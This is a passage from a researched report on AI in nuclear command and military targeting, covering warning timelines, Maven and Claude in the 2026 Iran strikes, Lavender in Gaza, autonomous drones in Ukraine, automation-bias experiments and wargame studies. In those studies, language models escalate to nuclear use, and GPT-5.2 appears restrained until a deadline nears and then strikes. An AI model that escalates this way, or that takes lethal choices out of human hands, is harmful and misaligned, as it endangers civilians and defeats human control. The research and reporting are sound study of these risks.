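The first difficulty with automatic response is that a hypersonic glider leaves flight time nearly unchanged, while removing radar confirmation and some knowledge of the target. An automatic system would receive the same single infrared alarm as the president and could act on it sooner, but it could not make the alarm more reliable.

Herbert Lin, who studies security and technology at Stanford University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI assigned to combine all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack. A realistic exercise recording contains everything the sensors would report, so exposing it takes someone who can look beyond the sensor data. Lin may be too pessimistic about 1979, since software with access to the officers' direct sensor feeds could have noticed, as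 they did, that the feeds contradicted the warning. His argument is stronger for cases in which a simulation reaches every feed or an intruder corrupts all of them.

Lin also writes that no serious proposal has emerged to let a computer decide to launch. Lowther and McGiffin's article comes close, and other analysts have treated it as one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which reports on a workshop of 30 specialists and officials, cites the article's 2024 version as an example of analysts calling for more reliance on automated systems, and even for delegating nuclear decisions to them.

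Another reply is that the United States already has much of what the first rejected remedy would provide, because its submarines at sea can retaliate after a surprise attack without new missiles on roads or railways. Lowther and McGiffin's concern that an attack might kill the president and break communication links is more serious, and submarines don't solve it. That concern is a reason to plan who would give the order after an attack, whereas a system that fires when sensors report an attack addresses a different problem.

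A machine might nevertheless deter better than a person, because an enemy can hope that a person will hesitate. Schwartz and Horowitz, in *Armageddon on Autopilot*, accept this and find it alarming. They ran a survey experiment with British members of parliament and members of the public. In the scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries, including Britain, with a nuclear strike if they helped Estonia. Participants found the threat more believable when an automated system would carry it out, and they were more likely to back down. The result is only suggestive, because people answering a questionnaire do not face the pressures that a government would, but it means that an automated threat could help an aggressor as well as a defender. Writing in War on the Rocks, they also cite the Cold War false alarms as evidence that a system which takes the decision away from a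 leader may do so because of a mistaken warning.

### How much time AI could save

A more widely held view is that AI should leave the decision with people and give them longer to make it. Shanahan notes that even scholars who worry about AI in nuclear command often see benefits in better early warning and more consistent tracking of enemy forces. Software could shorten the steps before and after the president's choice by detecting signs of an attack earlier, combining readings from many sensors faster than a crew can, and sending orders by the quickest working route.

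Blair's timetable puts a rough limit on how much time software could save. Of the 20 minutes that his chain takes apart from the president's thinking, software could plausibly shorten the crews' assessment (3 minutes), the briefing (1 minute) and the identification and transmission (3 minutes). The other 13 minutes cover the satellite's first detection, getting people to a telephone and the launch itself. Halving the seven minutes would give the president thirteen and a half minutes to think instead of ten. Eliminating them would still leave a chain of 13 minutes, one minute longer than the flight of a submarine missile that arrives in 12.

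The larger gain would have to come before the launch. If software detected unusual activity at a missile base or submarine port hours ahead, the president could already be on the phone or in a safer place when satellites detected a missile's plume. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads Strategic Command, made this case at an intelligence conference in August 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He said that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would see them, giving leaders more warning, and that he wanted to combine data from space sensors with other intelligence.

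Earlier signs are less certain, though. Missile crews disperse for exercises, and submarines leave port for many reasons. A government that believes it can see an attack coming also has a reason to stop it. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* warns that the Pentagon's work on predicting launches is tied to "left of launch" operations, which try to disable missiles before anyone fires them. The phrase goes back to a 2014 memo between the heads of the Army and Navy about missile defence that did not rely on shooting missiles down. The magazine openly criticises the policy, but Lowther and McGiffin, who do not, made the same connection when they paired better warning with a policy of striking first.

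### Whether leaders would keep the minutes

Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop agreed that a longer decision window would be valuable, but others feared that trying to lengthen it with AI would shorten it instead, because AI analysis encourages people to decide faster and raises the tempo of a conflict. Slovic and Lin (2026) add in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI can speed up escalation between states and overload decision-makers with information. If a president spends the extra minutes reading more reports, the longer window adds no time to think.

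Strategic Air Command set a precedent for using warning time to launch forces rather than to deliberate. It used the 15 minutes' notice from the Thule radars to get its bombers into the air, though bombers, unlike missiles, could be recalled.

Correll told the same conference that adversaries could use advanced AI to support targeting "in ways that compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks", according to Breaking Defense's *'No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,' STRATCOM chief says*. If American software saves three minutes but an enemy's software finds American command posts or missile launchers three minutes sooner, the president gains no time to decide. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) describes AI as improving strategic warning and targeting while adding vulnerabilities that could lead to unintended nuclear escalation.

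No public test has shown which effect would be larger. The workshop participants knew of no American guidance for judging a proposed use of AI in nuclear command, or for comparing it with changes that need no AI. One such change, planning for a delayed response, would give a president hours or days to decide, but some of the silo missiles would be lost. The three or four minutes saved by faster processing look small by comparison, and would matter mainly to a president determined to launch the silo missiles before they were hit.

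ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with former officials, also discusses whether better data reduces nuclear risk or only makes escalation faster and harder to follow. The officials included Chris McGuire, once the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia.

### What Strategic Command wants

Correll's predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, said in October 2024 that Strategic Command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". He explained the following month what he had in mind. If a president asked how to carry out a particular idea, he would rather promise options in "a couple of minutes" than say that he would get back to him in a couple of hours. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) collects his remarks with those of Air Force and Space Force officers. Between them, they wanted AI to:

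- sort intelligence and sensor data that staff would otherwise have to discard
- report the condition of American forces
- choose the fastest and safest route for an order when an enemy has compromised some of the links
- predict equipment failures and spot trends in cyberattacks

In Cotton's example, the president's choice would depend less on plans written years earlier. But planners and lawyers now examine a new option during the hours it takes to prepare, and a plan ready in two minutes would get only two minutes of examination. Cotton specified that he was talking about planning, not deciding.

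The officers ruled out letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. Cotton said that Strategic Command would never have a version of the WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for nuclear matters, said that the president would always make the decision. In August 2026 Correll repeated that AI would not replace people in key decisions, but said that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in adopting new technology.

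These assurances don't cover the steps before the decision. Lin describes a chain in which software processes the satellite and radar data and delivers a high-confidence recommendation to the president, with no one else involved. A human would still be in the loop, but would have only the information the software supplied. The officers also don't describe the human role consistently. TWZ reported them as saying that people must be "in or at least on the loop", and being on the loop is a much weaker safeguard.

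Major General Ty Neuman, who directed planning at the Air Force command responsible for bombers and silo missiles, gave a more modest reason for keeping people involved. He said that AI is only as good as its data, and that if the data is corrupt, there is no way to tell whether the output is right, so a human must check. That person would need separate access to the raw sensor readings and enough time to look at them, yet the benefit of AI that Neuman stressed most was speed.

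### Slower integration than expected

The plans are well ahead of the equipment. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop concluded that much of the American command system was too old to run current AI. They could not tell whether anyone was considering using generative AI, which produces text and images, in the system. They saw the delay as a chance to decide which functions to keep off limits to AI before new equipment arrived.

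In 2024, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued for the think tank CNAS that AI in nuclear operations offered opportunities as well as risks. In June 2026, they reported in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp 2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued on some, such as protecting the nuclear command system against cyberattack. China and the United States had agreed in November 2024 that humans must control nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp considered this modest progress and a valuable first step, one they had called for two years earlier.

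The Pentagon was focusing on AI for intelligence analysis, planning, military operations and office work. Scharre and Depp wrote that it had already used AI in war, most notably to support intelligence analysis and planning for its operations in Iran.

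## From 2022: targeting at machine speed in conventional war

Officers who choose what to attack usually don't face the kind of deadline that an incoming missile imposes on a ship's crew, because most factories, depots and headquarters will still be there tomorrow. Even so, they now spend much less time on each decision. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, armies have used AI at every stage of an attack, and what people still decide depends on the stage at which it is used.

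| Stage of the attack | What the software does | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and ranking targets | Labels objects in video and images, and sorts them by importance | Whether the label is right and the object is a lawful target |
| Passing the target to a weapon | Proposes aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time | Which weapon to use, and whether to strike |
| Finishing an attack on a chosen target | Steers the drone after the radio link fails | The target, before the link fails |
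| Finishing an attack in a chosen area | Recognises a target in the area and steers towards it | The area and the kind of target |

### One screen from detection to strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. The project's main product is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the think tank CSIS, describes how the system is used in a strike. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target. An officer checks the label, compares the weapons that the software proposes, orders the strike and watches the result, all on one screen. Since late 2024 the system has also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

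Staff used to move each detection by hand through eight or nine systems. This was slow, but it probably gave several people a chance to notice a mistake.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS argues that such speed need not reduce analytical rigour. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that before these tools people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If that was true of the 2003 cell, its analysis amounted to the full-time work of more than 60 people. Even if software did all the gathering, the new cell could give each target at most about a third as much human analysis. Cukor's percentages were rough, but they suggest that the software reduced the time people spent on analysis as well as on clerical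 work.

### Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within a week. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in 38 days, about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI sifted data in seconds. He also said humans always made the final decision to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

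The software's contribution is less certain. The Washington Post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One (2026) cautioned against giving Claude too much credit or blame, since it is one part of a larger system. An opinion article published by Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, says that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day, up from fewer than 100 before AI. This figure is second-hand and describes capacity rather than strikes. If it is roughly right, the software could propose more than ten times as many targets as American forces hit, and weapons and people limited the campaign.

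On the first day an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. A preliminary military assessment found that American intelligence maps still showed the site as part of a military base, according to Klare. Officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology, and Klare considers AI's role unclear. Whoever or whatever put the school on the target list, an officer who checked it against the same map would have approved it after 20 seconds or after an hour. More time would have helped only if the officer had used it to check another source, such as a recent photograph.

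A commentary published by RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues that the campaign compressed human deliberation "to the vanishing point". Nobody outside the military can check this, because the Pentagon has not published how many officers reviewed targets or how long they took. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Planners may also have vetted many of the first day's targets long before the war.

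### Gaza: twenty seconds and the army's denial

The best-known claim about approval times comes from the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. In April 2024 they reported that after the Hamas attack of October 2023 the army used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and another called "Where's Daddy?" to track them to their homes.

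Before the war, the army had allowed such assassinations only after a thorough assessment showed that the target was a senior Hamas operative, according to Fortune (2024). Officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence behind each name, according to the passage reproduced by Longreads (2024). One source said people acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

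The Israeli army rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, according to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. It also said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of each target, The Conversation reports.

The army's and the officers' accounts contradict each other about what Lavender is. They may both be true about the time spent on reviews, since the army was stating a rule and the officers were describing what they did. The officers are anonymous, and no public records show how long reviews took. But +972 had six sources, and an Israeli intelligence officer told a different outlet, Middle East Eye, that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

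*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) cites the same reporting for an error rate of about 10 percent. The errors included people with little or no connection to a militant group. A 20-second check that the target is male would catch these errors only when the person marked was a woman.

### The approval arithmetic

An eight-hour shift has 28,800 seconds. The time available for each target is:

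Seconds per target = officers × 28,800 ÷ targets

One officer with 100 targets has 288 seconds for each, or nearly five minutes. With 1,000 targets the officer has about 29 seconds, without a break. The formula can also be turned round to give the number of officers a commander needs on a shift:

| Review time per target | 100 targets a day | 350 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
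| 20 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 8 | 21 |
| 30 minutes | 7 | 22 | 63 |

Spending half an hour reviewing each of 1,000 targets would take 63 officers, about 3 percent of the staff in the 2003 targeting cell. An army that could staff that cell could also staff the reviews, although people who can read raw intelligence are scarcer than people who can operate a screen. Extra reviewers who see only the software's summary would add time but no information.

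The reported figures from Gaza suggest that the army did not have to work so quickly. Amoroso and colleagues quote sources who said that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 100 targets in 33 minutes. The 20-second and 100-a-day figures may refer to different systems, but even if Lavender had produced 20,000 names in 30 days, ten officers would still have had about seven minutes for each.

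A cap on targets would force commanders to slow down or find more reviewers. Ten officers who each work eight hours and take ten minutes per target can approve 480 a day, near the top of the 300 to 500 a day that CSIS estimated for the Iran campaign after three weeks, according to Al-Monitor. A cap would also give more influence to whatever ranks the list. If software proposed 5,000 targets in a day, about 90 percent would never reach an officer. This would not directly kill civilians, since nobody attacks those targets, but a badly ranked list could keep officers from reviewing the most important ones.

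These averages combine very different targets. A desert radar that planners identified months ago needs less review than a man at home with his family, so a sensible cap would apply mainly to targets near civilians.

### How approval becomes nominal

An army can keep a rule that an officer must approve every target even as approval loses its effect. Suppose software begins to produce more targets and the commander does not add officers. No rule requires the officers to open the intelligence behind each target, so they stop doing it to keep up. Their superiors start counting approvals, and after a few months an officer who spends ten minutes on a target looks slow. The officers no longer have the time or the information to change the outcome.

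One source in the Gaza reporting compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced. Amoroso and colleagues add that officers may be blamed if they overrule the software and this turns out badly, but can blame the software if they accept a bad recommendation. They also expect automation bias, because the recommendation is on the screen while the evidence against it may take effort to find, and people under time pressure tend to treat what they can see as all there is.

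Proposed remedies include systems designed around the human reviewer, clear responsibility within the chain of command, and training against automation bias. Training seems the weakest of these if superiors still reward volume.

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns of a similar drift outside targeting, as AI tools become routine across military computing.

### Drones that lose their radio link

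For drone operators in Ukraine, the lack of a working radio link is a bigger problem than the lack of time. Both armies jam signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target. The usual solution, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy, is software that stays locked on a target the operator has designated and steers the drone for the last few seconds.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes cockpit footage in which the decision is made at target confirmation. An on-screen message shows that the drone is awaiting this confirmation, and about six seconds later it has locked on. If the link then fails, nobody can call the drone back. In November 2025 a Ukrainian drone finished an attack on a probable Russian tank in this way, according to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous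 race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026).

In Ukrainian tests in September 2026, a drone had to lock on to its target from at least 500 metres away. At 25 metres per second, it would take at least 20 seconds to reach the target, and a civilian could walk into view in that time. Losing control at this stage is not new, because an artillery shell cannot be recalled either.

AI guidance raises drone hit rates from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent, and one or two drones often do the work of eight or nine, according to CSIS figures reported by The Decoder, a technology news site. The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the equipment. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. Six of the seven companies in that month's tests passed, according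 to the OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026).

Operators of longer-range drones make a less specific decision. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) relays the ministry's description, in which an operator flies the drone to a grid square and the software then navigates by comparing the ground with stored satellite images, recognises military equipment and dives at it. The ministry says, correctly, that a human decides to use the technology, but that person approves an area and a kind of target rather than choosing the vehicle. The ministry also says that the software can tell real equipment from decoys. Russian crews have started painting vehicles with zebra stripes to confuse the software.

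### Who chose the target in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 about six Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three civilians. According to the New York Times investigation summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drones carried cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting. In the wreckage, investigators found small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. One computer was unencrypted, so they could see the stored terrain images and the kinds of object the software had been trained to attack. They believe an operator sent the drones to the station and the software chose the aim point, probably the propane tanks.

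The evidence is fairly strong, but it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and the Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, not the one that killed people. The Times called the drone fully autonomous, while the weapons specialist writing in Salon called the strike a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting because people had picked the petrol station. The deaths resulted from the human decision to attack a petrol station in a city, the software's choice of aim point, and poor steering, which made the drone miss.

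Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that in 2024 ten Ukrainian drones cut their own communication links near Chasiv Yar, then found and killed Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, but its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that its forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Salon describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that appears able to search for and attack targets without an operator.

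An older and broader CSIS study found that systems in Ukraine typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. Fully autonomous systems still seem to be a small part of the millions of drones in use. But the airframe, camera and computer can be identical in both kinds, so a software update could remove the operator's choice of target without any visible change to the weapon. Governments agreed in November 2026 to spend two years drafting rules for autonomous weapons, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Anyone checking compliance might have to rely on finding wreckage with an unencrypted computer inside.

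### Whether the speed is necessary

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argues that an army that can hit targets within seconds of finding them, instead of hours, makes its opponent obsolete. The argument is strongest for targets that move. A missile launcher may drive away within ten minutes of firing, so an officer who takes fifteen minutes to decide may be too late. American officials also said that rapid strikes kept Iran from rebuilding its forces. Destroying air defences on the first day protects aircraft that fly on later days.

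Amoroso and colleagues separate "inherent" shortages of time, as in a missile warning, from "induced" ones, which commanders create by expecting people to keep up with software. Much of the Iranian target list fits the second description. It included about 1,450 industrial sites, and factories don't move. Commanders may have good reasons to strike a factory on a particular day, but they can weigh those against the value of another hour's review. Waiting is harder when the opponent is also speeding up, although a side that controls the air, as the United States did over Iran, can still wait.

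Enemy jamming puts pressure on militaries to remove the operator, but it does not force them to. Russia has fielded many drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed and keeps a person in control until impact. The cable limits the drones' range, so they do not suit every mission.

Supporters also say that AI can reduce harm. Maven can show civilian populations on the same map as the target, and a drone that hits the first time leaves fewer stray warheads. But a higher hit rate does not show that the targets were chosen correctly. Wrong strikes can also increase with the number of strikes. If software halved the share of wrong targets from 10 to 5 percent but raised the number of strikes from 100 to 1,000, wrong strikes would rise from 10 to 50. No published count shows how the share of wrong targets or the number of strikes changed in Gaza, Iran or Ukraine.

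### When both sides respond automatically

Small Wars Journal warns of a "flash crash" on the battlefield. The term comes from May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another sent American share prices down and back up within about half an hour. In a military version, one side's software treats an approaching drone as an attack and fires at its launcher, and the other side's software fires back.

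The outcome depends on how strongly each side responds. If every response is *r* times the size of the last one:

Weapons in the *n*th response = *r*^*n*

Suppose an exchange starts with one shot, each response takes 30 seconds, and each side answers with one and a half times as many weapons as it received. After five minutes, the tenth response uses about 58 weapons. In Blair's timetable, staff need about five minutes just to get the president and advisers onto a call, and news of a border clash would probably take longer to reach them. After ten minutes, a single response would need more than 3,000 weapons, so one side would have run out. If each side instead answered with 80 percent of what it received, the exchange would die out before staff could set up the call.

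The numbers are invented, and no public record describes such an exchange. In Ukraine both sides have already decided to fight, and many of their drones take several minutes to arrive. The danger is greater in a standoff, where nobody has decided to start a war. Commanders could reduce it by limiting the size of automatic responses and requiring a person's approval for anything larger. They might resist, because an enemy who discovered the limit could exploit it.

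### From conventional speed to nuclear decisions

The Pentagon wants to connect the sensors and commanders of all its services through a programme called CJADC2. Maven is becoming a central part of it, and the 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that one of the five lines of effort in the programme's strategy is to integrate nuclear command and control. This is still mostly a plan. Auditors found in 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the programme, and no public source shows Maven handling nuclear warnings or orders.

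Faster conventional war could still cut the time for a nuclear decision. About 15 percent of the targets in Iran, more than 2,000, were command-and-control sites. At the first day's pace, that share would mean roughly 150 such sites in 24 hours, or one every ten minutes. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but against a nuclear-armed opponent whose headquarters control both conventional and nuclear forces, strikes at that pace could destroy the means of ordering retaliation within a day.

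RAND researchers who studied non-nuclear command systems for the British Foreign Office found that doubt over whether its command and retaliatory forces would survive an attack could encourage a government to strike first. They also found that dispersed and resilient command systems could strengthen deterrence, but that current trends were, on balance, potentially destabilising.

Shared networks could also bring conventional habits into nuclear command. Staff used to approving a ranked list within seconds might accept a nuclear warning just as quickly if it appeared on the same kind of screen. Checking the warning instead would take time. Amoroso and colleagues argue that even a very accurate system makes occasional mistakes, so the time spent checking its output could cancel the time it saved. A four-minute check, for example, would take longer than the three and a half minutes that faster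 software might save in Blair's timetable.

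## 2018–2026: experiments on people and AI models deciding under pressure

An officer needs time to check a machine's output and some reason to doubt it. Researchers study this by giving people a task, showing them advice from a machine and recording whether they change their answers. They look for automation bias, in which people trust the machine too much, and the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice that is better than their own judgment. In a warning centre, an operator with automation bias might miss a real attack because the software raised no alert, or report a false one because the software raised an alert.

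### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents identified aircraft with help from a person or an algorithm whose competence was described as high or low. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. People with a little experience relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introduction to AI might leave them more prone to error than no training at all.

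In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the experiment at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, and reported it in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey. Each cadet identified the target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Compared with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, the cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm matched its quality better.

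Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets may also have done better partly because they had used AI more, since experience with AI affects automation bias. They took their survey nearly two years after Horowitz and Kahn published the public one, and AI chatbots spread widely in between. More than half of those invited to the cadet survey didn't finish it.

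Changing an answer is not in itself a sign of bias. Suppose there are two possible answers, a person alone is right with probability *h*, the adviser is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree:

Chance that the adviser is right = *a*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

If the person is right 70 percent of the time and the adviser 90 percent, the adviser is right in 79 percent of disagreements, so switching to the adviser's answer makes sense. If the adviser is right only 60 percent of the time, the figure drops to 39 percent and switching is a mistake.

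### How far a survey resembles a warning centre

Missile warning differs from these tasks mainly because real attacks are so rare. Before any alarm, a warning officer has reason to think an attack thousands of times less likely than no attack, while someone looking at a picture of an aircraft has no reason to favor one answer so heavily. The officer therefore has good reason to doubt any single alarm, even from a reliable sensor. Officers also work in teams, follow a checklist and know how serious a mistake could be, which should make them more careful than someone answering a questionnaire.

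In 2023 Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the general public by arguing that fairly junior staff identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to differ from other people. The West Point result weakens that defence, because the cadets did differ. But cadets are not warning officers either, and the improvement may not carry over to people who have watched the same screen for years.

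Neither experiment was designed to test time pressure. Horowitz and Kahn cited earlier research in which time limits made automation bias more likely, and treated that effect as established. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey, whereas American warning crews have about three minutes to assess an attack. A crew could therefore show more automation bias than the cadets, even with better training.

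Accurate software may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A missile warning system correctly reports nearly every day that nobody is attacking. Planting false reports in exercises would give crews some practice at disagreeing with the system.

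People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues count the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion because the crew's beliefs overrode what the ship's computer recorded. They slightly overstate the case by saying that the computer had identified a civilian airliner, which it could not do.

### Why a believable automatic threat is tempting

In the British survey described earlier, people found a nuclear threat more believable when a machine would carry it out. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains this with an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it happen, because only the other driver can still swerve. Leaders can similarly limit their own choices by staking their reputation on a public threat or adopting launch on warning, but automation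 limits them more.

The temptation can be put in numbers. A government gains from automating a threat if:

Added chance that the opponent gives in × value of winning > added chance of accidental war × cost of that war

Suppose automation raises the chance of winning a dispute by 20 percentage points, and an accidental nuclear war would be 1,000 times as bad as winning is good. Automation is then worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of accidental war. No government could measure a risk that small. But a leader in a crisis can see the benefit of winning, and may persuade himself that the engineers have dealt with the risk.

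Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that fear of losing control could also deter states from automating. They are more worried about governments that want to change borders. They used an experiment because there is no historical data on nuclear coercion with automated systems.

In an experiment, however, the researchers tell participants that the system is automatic. A real opponent would have to believe that the system existed and that nobody could switch it off, without being able to inspect the software. A government might get some of the benefit by bluffing. It might also build the system only for its opponent to assume it was bluffing, which would leave the government with the risk and no advantage.

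### AI models as national leaders

Researchers have also put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the role of leaders or their advisers. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in a wargame. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated and a few games ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China crisis that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

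The most detailed later study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In it, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, for 329 turns in all.

Each model led one of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn it assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a score from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the actions' descriptions.

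The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given score. Each model played 12 games against rivals and both sides of one game against itself, which counts as 14 in total, so 7 percent means it reached that score once.

| Score reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or more: announces that it is considering nuclear weapons, or goes further | 100% | 100% | 93% |
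| 450 or more: fires a tactical nuclear weapon, or goes further | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or more: threatens cities, or goes further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000: full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne reports "tactical nuclear use" in 95 percent of the games, or 20 of 21. That figure counts every score of 450 or more, including threats against cities (850 and 950), which a model could make without firing anything. Payne mentions three cases in which a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so the number of games with actual nuclear use may be somewhat lower.

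Full strategic war was much rarer. Gemini deliberately chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game in which the instructions described an imminent enemy first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident, when the game raised its choices of 950 and 725 to 1,000. The game sometimes made a model's choice more extreme to imitate technical failures and unauthorised acts. Some of the paper's footnotes say GPT-5.2 chose strategic war, but the main text makes clear that it did not.

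No model picked any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The mildest action any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of all actions. Opponents reduced their level of escalation after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

### What the deadlines changed

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory would win. A side could also win outright by building a large enough lead. Eleven of the 12 games with deadlines ended in an outright win, six of them well before the deadline. The average action is the mean score of all the actions a model took.

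| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses, no deadline | 6–0 | 1–3 | 0–4 |
| Wins and losses, deadline | 2–4 | 3–5 | 6–2 |
| Average action, no deadline | 187 | 183 | 78 |
| Average action, deadline | 198 | 180 | 200 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed much under a deadline. It reached 450 in all eight games with a deadline, but in only one of six without, counting its game against itself as two. If the deadline had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 0.3 percent of the time.

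This doesn't prove that the deadline was the cause, because Payne did not run the same crisis with and without one. The deadline games used different stories, some of which encouraged escalation. In one, the models read that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". The clearest case is a contest over mining rights, whose instructions did not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 played it twice, reached scores between 450 and 725, and won both times.

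The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and nobody could retaliate after the last turn, whereas a real leader who fires a nuclear weapon has to face the consequences. GPT-5.2's reasoning on the final turn of one mining game included the statement that there was "no future turn to recover".

These deadlines also did not reproduce a shortage of decision time, because a model went through the same steps of assessment and forecasting on the final turn as on the first. The games tested what a model did when defeat was close and certain. A president with seven minutes to decide may face that situation too, but he also has less time to think.

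The result is more useful for testing AI than for predicting a war. Opponents that had learned to predict restraint from GPT-5.2 kept predicting restraint until the model struck. A government that tested the model only in crises without a deadline could also have wrongly predicted restraint.

### The same question asked five times

Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, used a simpler test on more models. Their benchmark, released in August 2026, has 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation in a crisis. The rest cover arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and added sentences to some versions, producing 9,514 prompts. Each of the eight models answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

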